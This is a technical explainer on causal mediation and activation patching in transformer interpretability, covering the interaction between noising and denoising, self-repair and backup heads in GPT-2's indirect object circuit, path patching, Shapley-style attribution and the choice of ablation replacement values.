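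The formula also explains a result in artificial models. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers use its output to test circuit-finding methods because they know the correct circuit in advance. In a standard collection of 129 such programs, 99 had practically no interaction for any mediator and any pair of inputs. Tracr gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if one operation combines the mediator's output with something else that the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts. Passing these tests is therefore little evidence that a method can handle interaction, which makes noising and denoising give different results in real models.

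Closeness may not fully explain the high correlation with swapped names. In such a pair, either sentence can be the clean one, and exchanging them swaps a head's pure and total indirect effects, so its interaction changes sign. If a dataset contains both directions equally often, the average interaction is zero even if it is large in each pair. The same is true for subject–verb agreement if singular and plural sentences serve equally often as the clean input. A correlation near 1 between averages therefore does not guarantee that noising and denoising agree on an individual prompt.

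### Heads that noising or denoising misses

The circuit of Wang and colleagues also includes duplicate token heads, which detect that a name has already occurred, and induction heads, which detect the same thing by another route with help from previous token heads. The S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers. The circuit also has negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely. The label L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

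The effects below are in logits. The ranks run from the most helpful head (1) to the most harmful (144).

| Head | Group | Pure indirect | Interaction | Total indirect | Rank, pure | Rank, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
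| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 resembles an input to an OR gate. Putting its clean output into an ABC run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head does. Noising it, which means replacing its output in a clean run with its ABC value, lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the model largely makes up for the loss. Noising L9H6, a name mover, improves the answer on average, so a researcher who relied on noising would conclude that this head hurts performance on the task.

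L8H6 resembles an input to an AND gate. It has the largest total indirect effect of all 144 heads and almost no pure indirect effect. The choice of corrupted sentence helps explain this. L8H6 gives later heads information about which name to avoid, but an ABC sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John". The name movers therefore can't copy either name, wherever they attend, and the logit difference between the two hardly changes. L5H5 and L3H0, which supply information to the S-inhibition heads, show the same pattern.

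L10H7 is harmful in both experiments. Noising it in the clean run raises the logit difference by 1.249, and denoising it in the ABC run lowers the difference by 1.614. The positive interaction means that the head does less harm when the rest of the run is clean, not that it helps.

Of the circuit's 26 heads, 19 rank in the top 26 under noising and 14 under denoising. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads are in the top 26 under noising, but only L5H5 is under denoising. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank 4–12 under denoising but fall to 15–128 under noising. Together, the two lists include 23 of the circuit's heads. The other three are the two negative name movers and L11H2, a backup head that also lowers the logit difference in both experiments.

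Those three are missing only because the ranking takes signs into account. Ranking by absolute size puts the negative name movers among the six largest total indirect effects and L9H6 ninth. Some of the reported failures therefore come from sorting harmful heads to the bottom, which is easy to fix, but the contrast between L9H9 and L8H6 would remain.

The comparison also somewhat favors noising, because Wang and colleagues found the circuit partly by noising with ABC sentences. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds the same division without relying on that circuit. It reports that noising methods can recover AND gates completely and that denoising methods can recover OR gates.

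### Self-repair

Disabling a component reduces a model's performance less than expected. Wang and colleagues found this in 2022 when they disabled the name mover heads in GPT-2. They suggested that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had led the model to develop backups.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla 7B, that had no dropout in its training. They used 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Before and after each replacement, they measured every layer's direct contribution, which is the amount that its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer without passing through later layers. (This differs from the direct effects discussed earlier, which are effects of the input that bypass a mediator.)

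They found two kinds of compensation. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the preferred answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the lost contribution explained 92% of its variance. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from the MLPs. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation to arise.

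*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a model ten times as large and again found that direct contributions were a poor guide to the effect of patching. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that later layers might weaken overly strong logits, or that mixing activity from two prompts might have side effects. They suspected backup behavior only in a separate set of confusing results, which showed the effects of patching for each answer letter.

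Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from selected prompts to ordinary training text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models tested had some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so disabling the head improved the prediction.

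Part of the compensation came from LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream vector shorter, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this compensates for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they treat the figure as rough because they had to cap extreme ratios at 0% and 100%. A few MLP neurons accounted for much of the rest. In Llama 7B, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's contribution in more than 40% of the cases examined.

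Self-repair and negative interaction are different, though both make a component look less important under noising. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a logit, which causes a later component to subtract 0.7x. Disabling the first component lowers the logit by only 0.3x, so the self-repair is 0.7x. Denoising the first component raises the logit by the same 0.3x, so the pure and total indirect effects are equal and the mediated interaction is zero.

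Self-repair measures how later layers modify a component's contribution in one context, while interaction measures whether the component's overall effect differs between two contexts. A later component that always cancels the same fraction produces self-repair without interaction. McGrath and colleagues describe a different toy model, in which a later component does nothing while an earlier one works and takes over when it fails. This model is effectively an OR gate, so it has both self-repair and negative interaction. L8H6 has a large interaction unrelated to self-repair, because removing it makes later heads work worse.

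Much of the self-repair in real models may be proportional. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a compensating component was already opposing the disabled component, rather than switching on in response to damage. They gradually changed the activity of a few important neurons from its value for a true statement to its value for a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how much other units contributed to the model's verdict. The contributions followed nearly straight lines, whereas those of a unit that switched on in response to damage would stay flat at first and then rise. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 units had a reliable slope. Of these, 52 opposed the neurons and 16 reinforced them.

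The slopes were also similar for true and false statements, with a rank correlation of 0.83. To the extent that a unit's slope is the same in both contexts, it produces self-repair without interaction, as the component that subtracts 0.7x does. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves also fit their data. When they pushed the activity beyond its natural range, the straight lines no longer fit.

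### Backup heads

Backup heads seem like the clearest case in which repair and interaction should coincide. If a backup does the same job as the name movers, its own contribution should matter less while they are working, which would give it a negative interaction. It should also matter more once they are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by noising the three name movers together and then measuring each backup head's total indirect effect again:

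| Backup head | Mediated interaction | Total indirect effect, name movers intact | Total indirect effect, name movers noised |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | −0.368 | +0.113 | +0.098 |
| L10H1 | −0.146 | +0.110 | +0.127 |
| L10H6 | −0.132 | +0.177 | +0.274 |
| L9H0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| L10H2 | −0.074 | +0.052 | +0.312 |
| L11H2 | +0.002 | −0.359 | +0.237 |
| L11H9 | +0.015 | +0.045 | +0.111 |
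| L9H7 | +0.181 | +0.336 | +0.364 |

L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 have negative interactions, but removing the name movers hardly changes their effects. The effect of L11H2, whose interaction is practically zero, increases the most. L11H2 hurts task performance when the name movers are intact and helps when they are removed.

For L9H0, the mismatch arises because the name movers cannot influence its output. Two of them are in the same layer and the third is in the next one. For the other heads, it arises because mediated interaction compares a clean bypass with a corrupted one, and the name movers are only a small part of the bypass. Corrupting the bypass also changes the names in the sentence, the S-inhibition heads and the negative name movers. A head can depend on all of these without substituting for the name movers.

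Other experiments point to the same heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. The increases in the table above add up to 1.06, and L11H2 and L10H2 account for about four fifths of that total. The two studies measured different quantities, so the close match may be partly luck. But Ahmad and colleagues also found that L11H2 and L10H2 respond more strongly to two of the name movers than any other backup head does. In their experiment, L10H10 responded very little, and L10H1 and L10H6 showed no measurable response.

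Gong and colleagues then prevented the backup heads from responding by holding their outputs at their pre-removal values. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the response had offset part of the removal's effect. To find backup heads without knowing them in advance, they ranked every head by how much its effect grew when they removed the name movers. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

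Backup heads also account for only part of the compensation. L10H7, the stronger negative name mover, is a copy-suppression head, which lowers the logit of a name that the model is about to copy from the text. When that prediction is weaker, L10H7 lowers the logit less. Ahmad and colleagues found that its response to the two name movers was seven times as strong as that of any other head. Copy suppression may also explain some of L9H9's large negative interaction. "Mary" occurs in the clean sentence but not in the ABC sentence, so a head that suppresses copying from the text could oppose L9H9 in the clean run but not in the denoised one.

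*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both kinds of response in another model, Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text, one after another, backup heads contributed more and copy suppression fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from those ten heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response. At least in this model, the backup heads are not just responding to the loss of direct input from the heads they replace.

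### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that interaction is a diagnostic rather than a nuisance to remove. They argue that its size and sign can indicate that a conclusion depends on the prompts, or that a ranking will miss part of a mechanism.

An interaction that is large relative to the total indirect effect shows that one number cannot describe a head. L9H9, for example, has an interaction of −2.281 and a total indirect effect of 0.294. Measuring the interaction takes only one extra patched run per head for a researcher who already has the other three results. Without it, someone who noised L9H9 would have had no reason to suspect that the same head could produce most of the behavior by itself.

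The sign is harder to interpret. It is fairly consistent within the known groups in GPT-2 small. It is negative for the name movers and most of the backups that resemble them, and positive for the S-inhibition, duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. But it is also positive for the negative name movers, which relate to the rest of the circuit quite differently, so the groups could not have been recovered from the sign alone. For example, noising L8H6 makes the duplicate token heads less useful, but it halves the harm done by L10H7, a negative name mover, from −1.25 to −0.62.

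A small interaction is also weak evidence that a single-component score is reliable. The interaction of L11H2 is 0.002, so noising and denoising give almost the same result, which is that the head does harm. Both results are misleading about what the head does once the name movers are gone. As with the inputs of the majority gate, researchers can see its role only by patching several components together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that measuring interaction does not replace a search over groups of components, though they hope it can narrow that search.

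The evidence for inferring roles from interactions comes from one circuit in a 12-layer model. That circuit is unusually suitable because earlier researchers had already divided it into groups with distinct functions and had found the backups by disabling whole groups. In the larger models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared rankings but had no similar grouping to check what the interactions meant. In a model whose functions are spread across many components, a head's interaction may mix several relationships. The curvature formula still holds for such a model, but it gives only the size of the interaction, not which components cause it.

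## Paths, components and circuits

The scores discussed so far treat a component as a pathway. But an attention head receives information from many earlier components and passes it to many later ones, so patching the head changes every route that runs through it. Researchers can also patch a single connection between two components, or a single route from the input to the output. To test a proposed circuit, they patch dozens of components together. These choices can give very different shares for the same behavior and prompts.

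### Nodes, edges and paths

Lieberum and colleagues explain patching with a three-node graph in which A affects B both directly and through C. Replacing A's value everywhere gives its total effect on B. Replacing only the value that A passes to B, while C still receives the old one, gives the direct effect.

Suppose that A is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, that C copies A, and that B = 2A + C + A × C. B is then 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching the corrupted run in three ways gives three different results:

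| Patch | Where the clean value of A goes | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Node A | B and C | 4 |
| Edge from A to B | Only B | 2 |
| Path from A through C to B | Only C | 1 |

These are the numbers of the invented example, with C as the mediator and the edge from A to B as its bypass.

Patching an edge in a transformer takes only a subtraction and an addition, because the input to each component is the sum of all earlier outputs. To patch the edge from A to B, the researcher replaces B's input in the corrupted run, x, with x − A(a') + A(a) and leaves the inputs of all other components alone.

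In this small graph, patching the edge from A to C has the same effect as patching the path from A through C to B, because C sends its output only to B. If C also fed a fourth component, patching that edge would change the fourth component too. Patching the edge from C to B would affect everything C passes to B, including information that did not come from A. With the fourth component present, only patching the whole path would isolate what travels from A through C to B.

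This precision takes a lot of computation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, and 11,611 edges connect these components, the embedding and the logits. A path through one layer can use one of the 12 heads or skip them all, and can then use or skip the MLP. That gives 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths through the model's 12 layers.

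### Path-specific effects

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives a general definition of path-specific effects. Each variable passes its current value along a chosen set of edges, and passes the value it would have had without the exposure along all other edges. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the exposure in this modified system.

Choosing only the edge from exposure to outcome gives the pure direct effect, and choosing all the other edges gives the pure indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that denoising a transformer component measures a pure indirect effect, because the bypass edges keep their corrupted values. Corrupting the chosen paths in a clean run gives the total version of the effect instead.

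Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned this definition into a procedure for neural networks. Wang and colleagues had already patched the connections from one head to selected later heads, and path patching extends this to any set of paths. Their running example is a network with two layers, f and g, each of which adds its output to a residual stream. For an input x, the network computes

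x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)).

The input appears four times in this expression, once for each path to the output. Path patching gives each occurrence its own copy of the input:

x₁ + f(x₂) + g(x₃ + f(x₄)).

If all four copies are equal, this is the original network. The researcher patches the path through both layers by changing only x₄.

For example, let f(x) = x and g(s) = s², with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The outcome is 1 + 1 + 2² = 6 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

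| What is patched | Copies changed | Gain from denoising | Loss from noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through f and g | x₄ | 1 | 3 |
| Output of f | x₂ and x₄ | 2 | 4 |
| Output of g | x₃ and x₄ | 4 | 4 |

Patching the output of f changes two paths, since f feeds both g and the final output. Patching a single path is more specific, but denoising and noising still give different results. This is because g squares the sum of the path through both layers and another path, so the effect of each depends on the other. The share of the path through both layers is 1/6 when the other path is corrupted and 3/6 when it is clean.

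Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test an explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head predicts "athan", because that token followed "N" earlier. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one, and then copies values from the positions that match best. According to the explanation, a first-layer head records at "athan" that the preceding token was "N". The induction head's key at "athan" contains this information, so it matches the query from the second "N". The query and the value come directly from the tokens at their own positions.

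To test this, they kept the proposed paths into two induction heads and fed random text into the other paths. Their score is 100% if the model's loss (its penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) stays the same on every token, and 0% if the loss is as high as when every path through the two heads is randomized. Restricting only the heads' values to the proposed paths gave 64%, only their queries 49%, and only their keys 53%. Restricting all three together gave 28%. Adding further paths, mainly ones in which first-layer heads process the same token, raised the combined score to 49%.

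The three separate restrictions leave 36%, 51% and 47% unexplained, for a total of 134%, but the joint restriction leaves 72%. Part of this gap may arise because the score averages absolute changes in the loss, which need not add up even when the paths do not interact. Still, the three separate results are not enough to calculate the joint one.

### The recanting witness

Avin and colleagues also worked out which path-specific effects experiments can determine. In one of their examples, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Like toxicity in Miles's HIV study, pneumonia affects the outcome both directly and through the mediator, here the antibiotics. The calculation therefore requires the same patient's pneumonia status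 with AZT for the direct path and without AZT for the path through antibiotics.

Avin and colleagues call pneumonia a recanting witness because it can take a different value on each route. A recanting witness is a variable, other than the exposure, that lies on a chosen path from the exposure to the outcome and also has an unchosen path to the outcome.

Their proof compares two systems that no experiment can tell apart. It can be adapted to AZT with two imaginary populations:

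| When patients get pneumonia | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only with AZT | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Only without AZT | 1/3 | 0 |
| Always | 0 | 1/3 |
| Never | 0 | 1/3 |

In both populations, one third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT. Suppose that patients take antibiotics exactly when they have pneumonia, and die only if they have pneumonia and take no antibiotics. Then nobody dies, with or without AZT. If AZT could no longer change who takes antibiotics, it would kill the patients who get pneumonia only with AZT. These patients make up two thirds of the first population and one third of the second. Yet every experiment that assigns AZT, pneumonia or antibiotics gives the same results in both populations.

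Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the residual stream guarantees a recanting witness for every component. This is correct for a head in a later layer, because the stream entering the layer feeds both the head and its bypass. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) draws the same structure for a general variable L that affects both the mediator and the outcome.

The guarantee has exceptions. The stream entering the first layer is the embedded prompt. If the embedding counts as part of the exposure, the first-layer heads have no recanting witness, because the definition excludes the exposure itself. The result also depends on how much detail the graph includes. A network computes every intermediate value from the prompt without randomness, so a graph containing only the prompt, one head and the outcome is also accurate, and it has no recanting witness. A similar graph for AZT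 would be inaccurate if it left out pneumonia, because pneumonia also depends on unmeasured differences between patients.

A recanting witness does not prevent the calculation in a network, because a researcher can record the stream for both prompts. (Avin and colleagues note that the problem also disappears in linear models.) The researcher still has to decide which paths count as the pathway and how to attribute an effect that requires several of them.

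### Many valid decompositions

With a single mediator, there are two ways to split the total effect into a direct and an indirect part. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2015) shows how quickly the number of ways grows with more mediators. If one mediator can affect a second, the effect can take four paths: through neither, through only the first, through only the second, or through both. The two-layer network has the same four paths.

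The effect of each path has eight versions, because each of the other three paths can be in its exposed or unexposed state. Choosing one version for each path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums, of which 24 equal the total effect and are therefore decompositions of it. Each decomposition corresponds to one of the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders in which the four paths can be switched from unexposed to exposed. If neither mediator affects the other, there are three paths and six decompositions. With n ordered mediators there are 2ⁿ paths and (2ⁿ)! decompositions, which is 40,320 decompositions for n = 3.

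Many different decompositions of an effect can give similar estimates. Daniel and colleagues applied the method to 1,275 men in the Russian city of Izhevsk. Heavy drinking raised the men's systolic blood pressure by an estimated 7.63 mmHg (95% interval 3.89 to 11.37). The mediators were body mass index and GGT, a liver enzyme that body mass index can affect. Across all eight decompositions, the effect through GGT alone ranged from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg and the direct effect from 5.07 to 5.25 mmHg. The data contained little evidence of interaction, and without interaction all the decompositions agree. Sampling uncertainty was much larger than the differences between decompositions.

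Daniel and colleagues also suggest using fewer categories, by counting the path through both mediators as part of either the first mediator's effect or the second's. Patching one component at a time counts that path in both effects. In the two-layer network, denoising f gives 2 and denoising g gives 4. These add up to the total effect of 6, even though neither includes the direct path x₁, which contributes another 1.

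### The effect of patching a set

Researchers often choose a set of components by their individual scores, then patch the whole set. To relate the individual scores to the effect of patching the set, let L(S) be the loss in the outcome when a researcher noises every component in a set S. For a single component, L is its total indirect effect.

Take two components, P and Q. Noising P costs L(P). Noising Q as well brings the loss to L(P, Q), so Q costs a further L(P, Q) − L(P) once P has been noised. The cross-component interaction X is the difference between this cost and the cost of noising Q alone:

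X(P, Q) = L(P, Q) − L(P) − L(Q).

Rearranging gives the rule for two components:

L(P, Q) = L(P) + L(Q) + X(P, Q).

For three components, the loss is the sum of three single effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. The three-way interaction is the part of the loss that the single effects and pairwise interactions don't account for. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, in general, the effect of a set of components is the sum of its single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. A 26-head circuit has 67,108,837 interaction terms.

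The majority gate shows why the interaction terms matter. Noising any one input has an effect of 0, while noising any two or all three has an effect of 1. The single effects are therefore 0, each of the three pairwise interactions is 1, and the three-way interaction is 1 − 3 = −2. The single effects sum to 0, adding the pairwise interactions gives 3, and adding the three-way interaction gives the correct total of 1.

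Cross-component interaction differs from mediated interaction, which compares a component's effects in the clean and corrupted runs. The two are related when Q is the entire bypass of P, but with opposite signs. In an AND gate, noising either input lowers the output by 1 and noising both also lowers it by 1, so the cross-component interaction X is −1, while the mediated interaction is +1. A negative X means that noising one component leaves the other with less to contribute, as in a chain where a later component depends on an earlier one. A positive X is typical of redundancy, since losing one component makes the other more important.

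In the indirect object circuit, X is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. This is expected if the S-inhibition heads use information from the other heads.

### More heads noised, less damage

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also noised large groups of heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 indirect object prompts, using activity from the matching ABC prompts:

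| Heads noised | Mean loss in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Noising every head does less damage than noising the circuit alone. This also held for 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts cannot explain it. The cross-component interaction between the two groups is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, which gives −2.52 when calculated from the unrounded values.

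The heads outside the circuit therefore help when the circuit is intact, since noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit has been noised, they push the model toward the wrong name, since noising them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. The circuit accounts for 129% of the drop in logit difference from noising all heads, the other heads for 39% and the interaction for −68%.

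The greater-than task gives an example of a positive interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of early MLPs in GPT-2 small with their averages over prompts whose years end in 01. They measured the mean logit of the valid year endings minus that of the invalid ones. Removing MLP1 alone lowered this difference by 0.374, removing MLP2 alone by 0.517, and removing both by 1.107. The two separate effects add up to 0.891, about 80% of the joint effect, and the interaction is the remaining 0.216.

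In the first mapping of this circuit, the early MLPs form a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. Most of the interactions fit a chain. MLP0, for example, has interactions between −0.286 and −0.391 with the next three MLPs. But MLP2 has positive interactions with both MLP1 and MLP3, which suggests it can partly make up for the loss of either. Replacing the averages with activity from matched prompts gave the same pattern, with somewhat smaller positive values.

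### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full model's outcome when everything outside it is replaced. If C is the circuit and R is the rest of the components, this experiment noises R. Expressed as a recovery score,

faithfulness = 1 − L(R) / L(C and R).

Faithfulness therefore tests the effect of damaging the circuit's surroundings, not of removing the circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of removal called "kill", defined as L(C) / L(C and R). For the indirect object circuit, the losses in the table above give a faithfulness of 1 − 1.44/3.68 = 61% and a kill score of 4.75/3.68 = 129%. (Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% used different replacement values and a different denominator.) The gap of 68 percentage points is the cross-component interaction with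 its sign reversed. This is the same kind of disagreement that gave one mediator shares of 25% and 50%.

Removing components that many tasks rely on would also stop the behavior, so a high kill score does not show that a circuit is specific to that behavior. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore also reports a "net" score, which subtracts the average damage that removing the circuit does to other tasks.

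Completeness is the requirement that a circuit include everything the model uses for the behavior, including backups. In 2022 Wang and colleagues proposed testing it by removing the same subset K of the circuit's components from the circuit and from the full model, and checking that the two outcomes stay close. In the notation used here, the difference between those outcomes is

L(R and K) − L(K) = L(R) + X(R, K),

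where X(R, K) is the interaction between the rest of the model and the removed subset, each treated as one component. If K is empty, this is the test for faithfulness, and the indirect object circuit gives 1.44. If K is the whole circuit, it gives −1.08. A complete circuit would need a value near zero for every subset, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them.

A circuit can be faithful without being complete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* works out the smallest circuits that meet each requirement, using a simpler definition of completeness under which removing the circuit must stop the behavior. The smallest faithful circuit includes every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate, and the smallest complete circuit does the reverse. Both include all inputs whose effects add up. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore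 tend to leave out backups, and the faithfulness score will not show that they are missing.

### Replacing the rest or restoring the circuit

We can test whether a circuit is enough to produce a behavior by noising everything outside the circuit, as in the definition of faithfulness, or by denoising the circuit itself. Both methods aim to maintain or restore the full model's performance, but they can give opposite results.

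Suppose the behavior depends on a chain in which P processes the input, Q processes the output of P, and Q produces the answer:

| Proposed circuit | Clean run, rest noised | Corrupted run, circuit restored |
|---|---|---|
| Only P | 0% | 100% |
| Only Q | 0% | 100% |
| P and Q | 100% | 100% |

Restoring P works even if the proposed circuit omits Q, because Q then receives clean input and completes the computation. Restoring Q works even if the circuit omits P, because Q's saved activity already includes the upstream computation, as with the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" circuit. Noising everything outside the proposed circuit reveals either omission. If the circuit contains only P, the noised Q blocks the answer, and if it contains only Q, then Q has to recompute its output from a corrupted P.

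Miller and colleagues make the same point about edges. Inserting clean activity into a corrupted run lets the clean signal travel along edges outside the circuit. Corrupting all the edges outside the circuit in a clean run confines the clean signal to the circuit's edges. Corrupting whole components outside the circuit falls between these two tests in strictness, because it leaves open every connection between the circuit's components, including those the researcher hasn't proposed. Researchers who claim that a set of connections is enough for a behavior therefore need the stricter test on edges.

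### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value, which averaged the two indirect effects of a single mediator, also applies to sets of components. If we noise all the components one at a time, each component's share is the loss it adds, averaged over every possible order. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) applies this formula to attention heads, but it divides up a separate classifier's predictions rather than the effects of patching.

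Shapley shares always add up to the effect of patching the full set. They divide each interaction term equally among the components involved. The two greater-than MLPs each get half of the 0.216 interaction term, which brings MLP1 to 0.482 and MLP2 to 0.625, for a total of 1.107. Each input of the majority gate gets one third, which is clearly better than the score of zero it gets when inputs are patched one at a time.

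Daniel and colleagues average their 24 decompositions in the same way, although they do not use the name. For each path, the effect measured with the other three paths all unexposed gets a weight of 1/4, the effect with all three exposed gets 1/4, and the effect in each of the six mixed cases gets 1/12. For the path through both layers of the two-layer network, this gives (1 + 3)/2 = 2, or one third of the total. They know of no intuitive interpretation of such averages for two or more mediators, and recommend also reporting how much the versions of each effect vary.

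The indirect object heads show why the variation matters. If the circuit and the remaining heads are the two players, the circuit gets 95% of the loss and the remaining heads get 5%. But that 5% comes from averaging a gain of 1.44 when the circuit is intact with a harm of 1.08 when it is removed.

The shares also depend on how researchers group the components. If they merge two inputs of the majority gate into one component, noising that component stops the behavior, and noising the remaining input has no effect, whether it is noised first or second. The remaining input's share falls from one third to zero, although the gate is unchanged.

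An exact calculation requires the outcome for every subset. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that means 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, runs for each pair of prompts. Sampling random orders makes the calculation manageable. Each order takes about 144 patched runs, so 1,000 orders take about 144,000. That is still 1,000 times as many runs as noising each head once, and larger models have more heads and slower runs.

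*Slaying the Hydra* avoids scoring all subsets of heads by learning which ones are worth testing. Its method, JuntaLearner, repeatedly draws sets of heads, noises them, and makes the heads in the more damaging sets more likely to be drawn again. It begins with large sets, which can reveal joint effects, and gradually shrinks them to distinguish the individual heads.

The method can also hold some later components at their clean values so that they cannot compensate. The paper calls these components witnesses, but they are unrelated to recanting witnesses. Holding them fixed blocks the routes that run through them, so the result is a path-specific effect. Without this step, noising the name movers as a group lowers performance by 0.14, and noising their backups lowers it by 0.74. When effects are averaged over different choices of fixed components, the name movers have the larger effect, at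 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups. The first pair of numbers gives the effect of noising each group when the rest of the model is free to respond, and the second is closer to what each group contributes when it is not.

On five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner found circuits with better kill and net scores than fast approximations to patching, and did at least as well as noising every head separately. The compute it needs does not grow with the number of candidate components. But it ranks components rather than assigning them shares that add up to the total effect, so it can help researchers find a circuit but does not measure what percentage of the behavior each component carries.

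## Replacement values and outcome scales

The two faithfulness scores for the indirect object circuit, 87% and 61%, differ partly because the researchers replaced activity outside the circuit with different values. Wang and colleagues used average activity over many ABC prompts, while the later experiment used activity from a single matching ABC prompt. The same patched runs can also give different percentages depending on whether the outcome is measured in logits or probabilities.

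### What each replacement deletes

Researchers call it ablation when they replace a component's activity in order to remove its contribution. The usual replacements delete different things:

| Replacement | What it deletes | What it keeps or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | The component's whole output, including parts that are the same for every prompt | Keeps nothing |
| Activity from a run with noise on key words | Most of the information about those words | Can add activity unlike anything in training |
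| Mean over a set of prompts | Whatever varies across the set | Keeps whatever is constant across the set |
| Activity from a random prompt | Information about the current prompt | Keeps what all the prompts share, adds details of the other prompt |
| Activity from a matched prompt | Only the differences between the two prompts | Keeps everything the two share, adds details of the other prompt |
| Optimized constant | Information about the current prompt | Keeps or adds whatever fixed value suits the task best |

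Suppose a head's output causes later layers to predict a name. Zeroing the head would hurt performance on the indirect object task, but replacing its output with a mean over ABC prompts would have little effect, because a name also comes next in those prompts. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers should use zeros if they want their circuit to include this mechanism, and means if they want to take it for granted.

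Miller and colleagues found a clear case where the replacement value changes which connections belong in the circuit. They studied a small Tracr model that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One connection in this model carries information about each token's position, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resampling it, which means replacing its activity with that from another input, changes nothing, so the connection can be left out. An earlier evaluation had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and found that three automated methods, all based on resampling, failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer, all three recovered it perfectly.

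Of the replacements in the table, only activity from the corrupted run gives the total indirect effect. A constant gives the controlled direct effect instead, as zeroing did in the invented example.

### Deletion and spoofing

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information the model needs, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Wang and colleagues spoofed the S-inhibition heads when they substituted the other name in the sentence.

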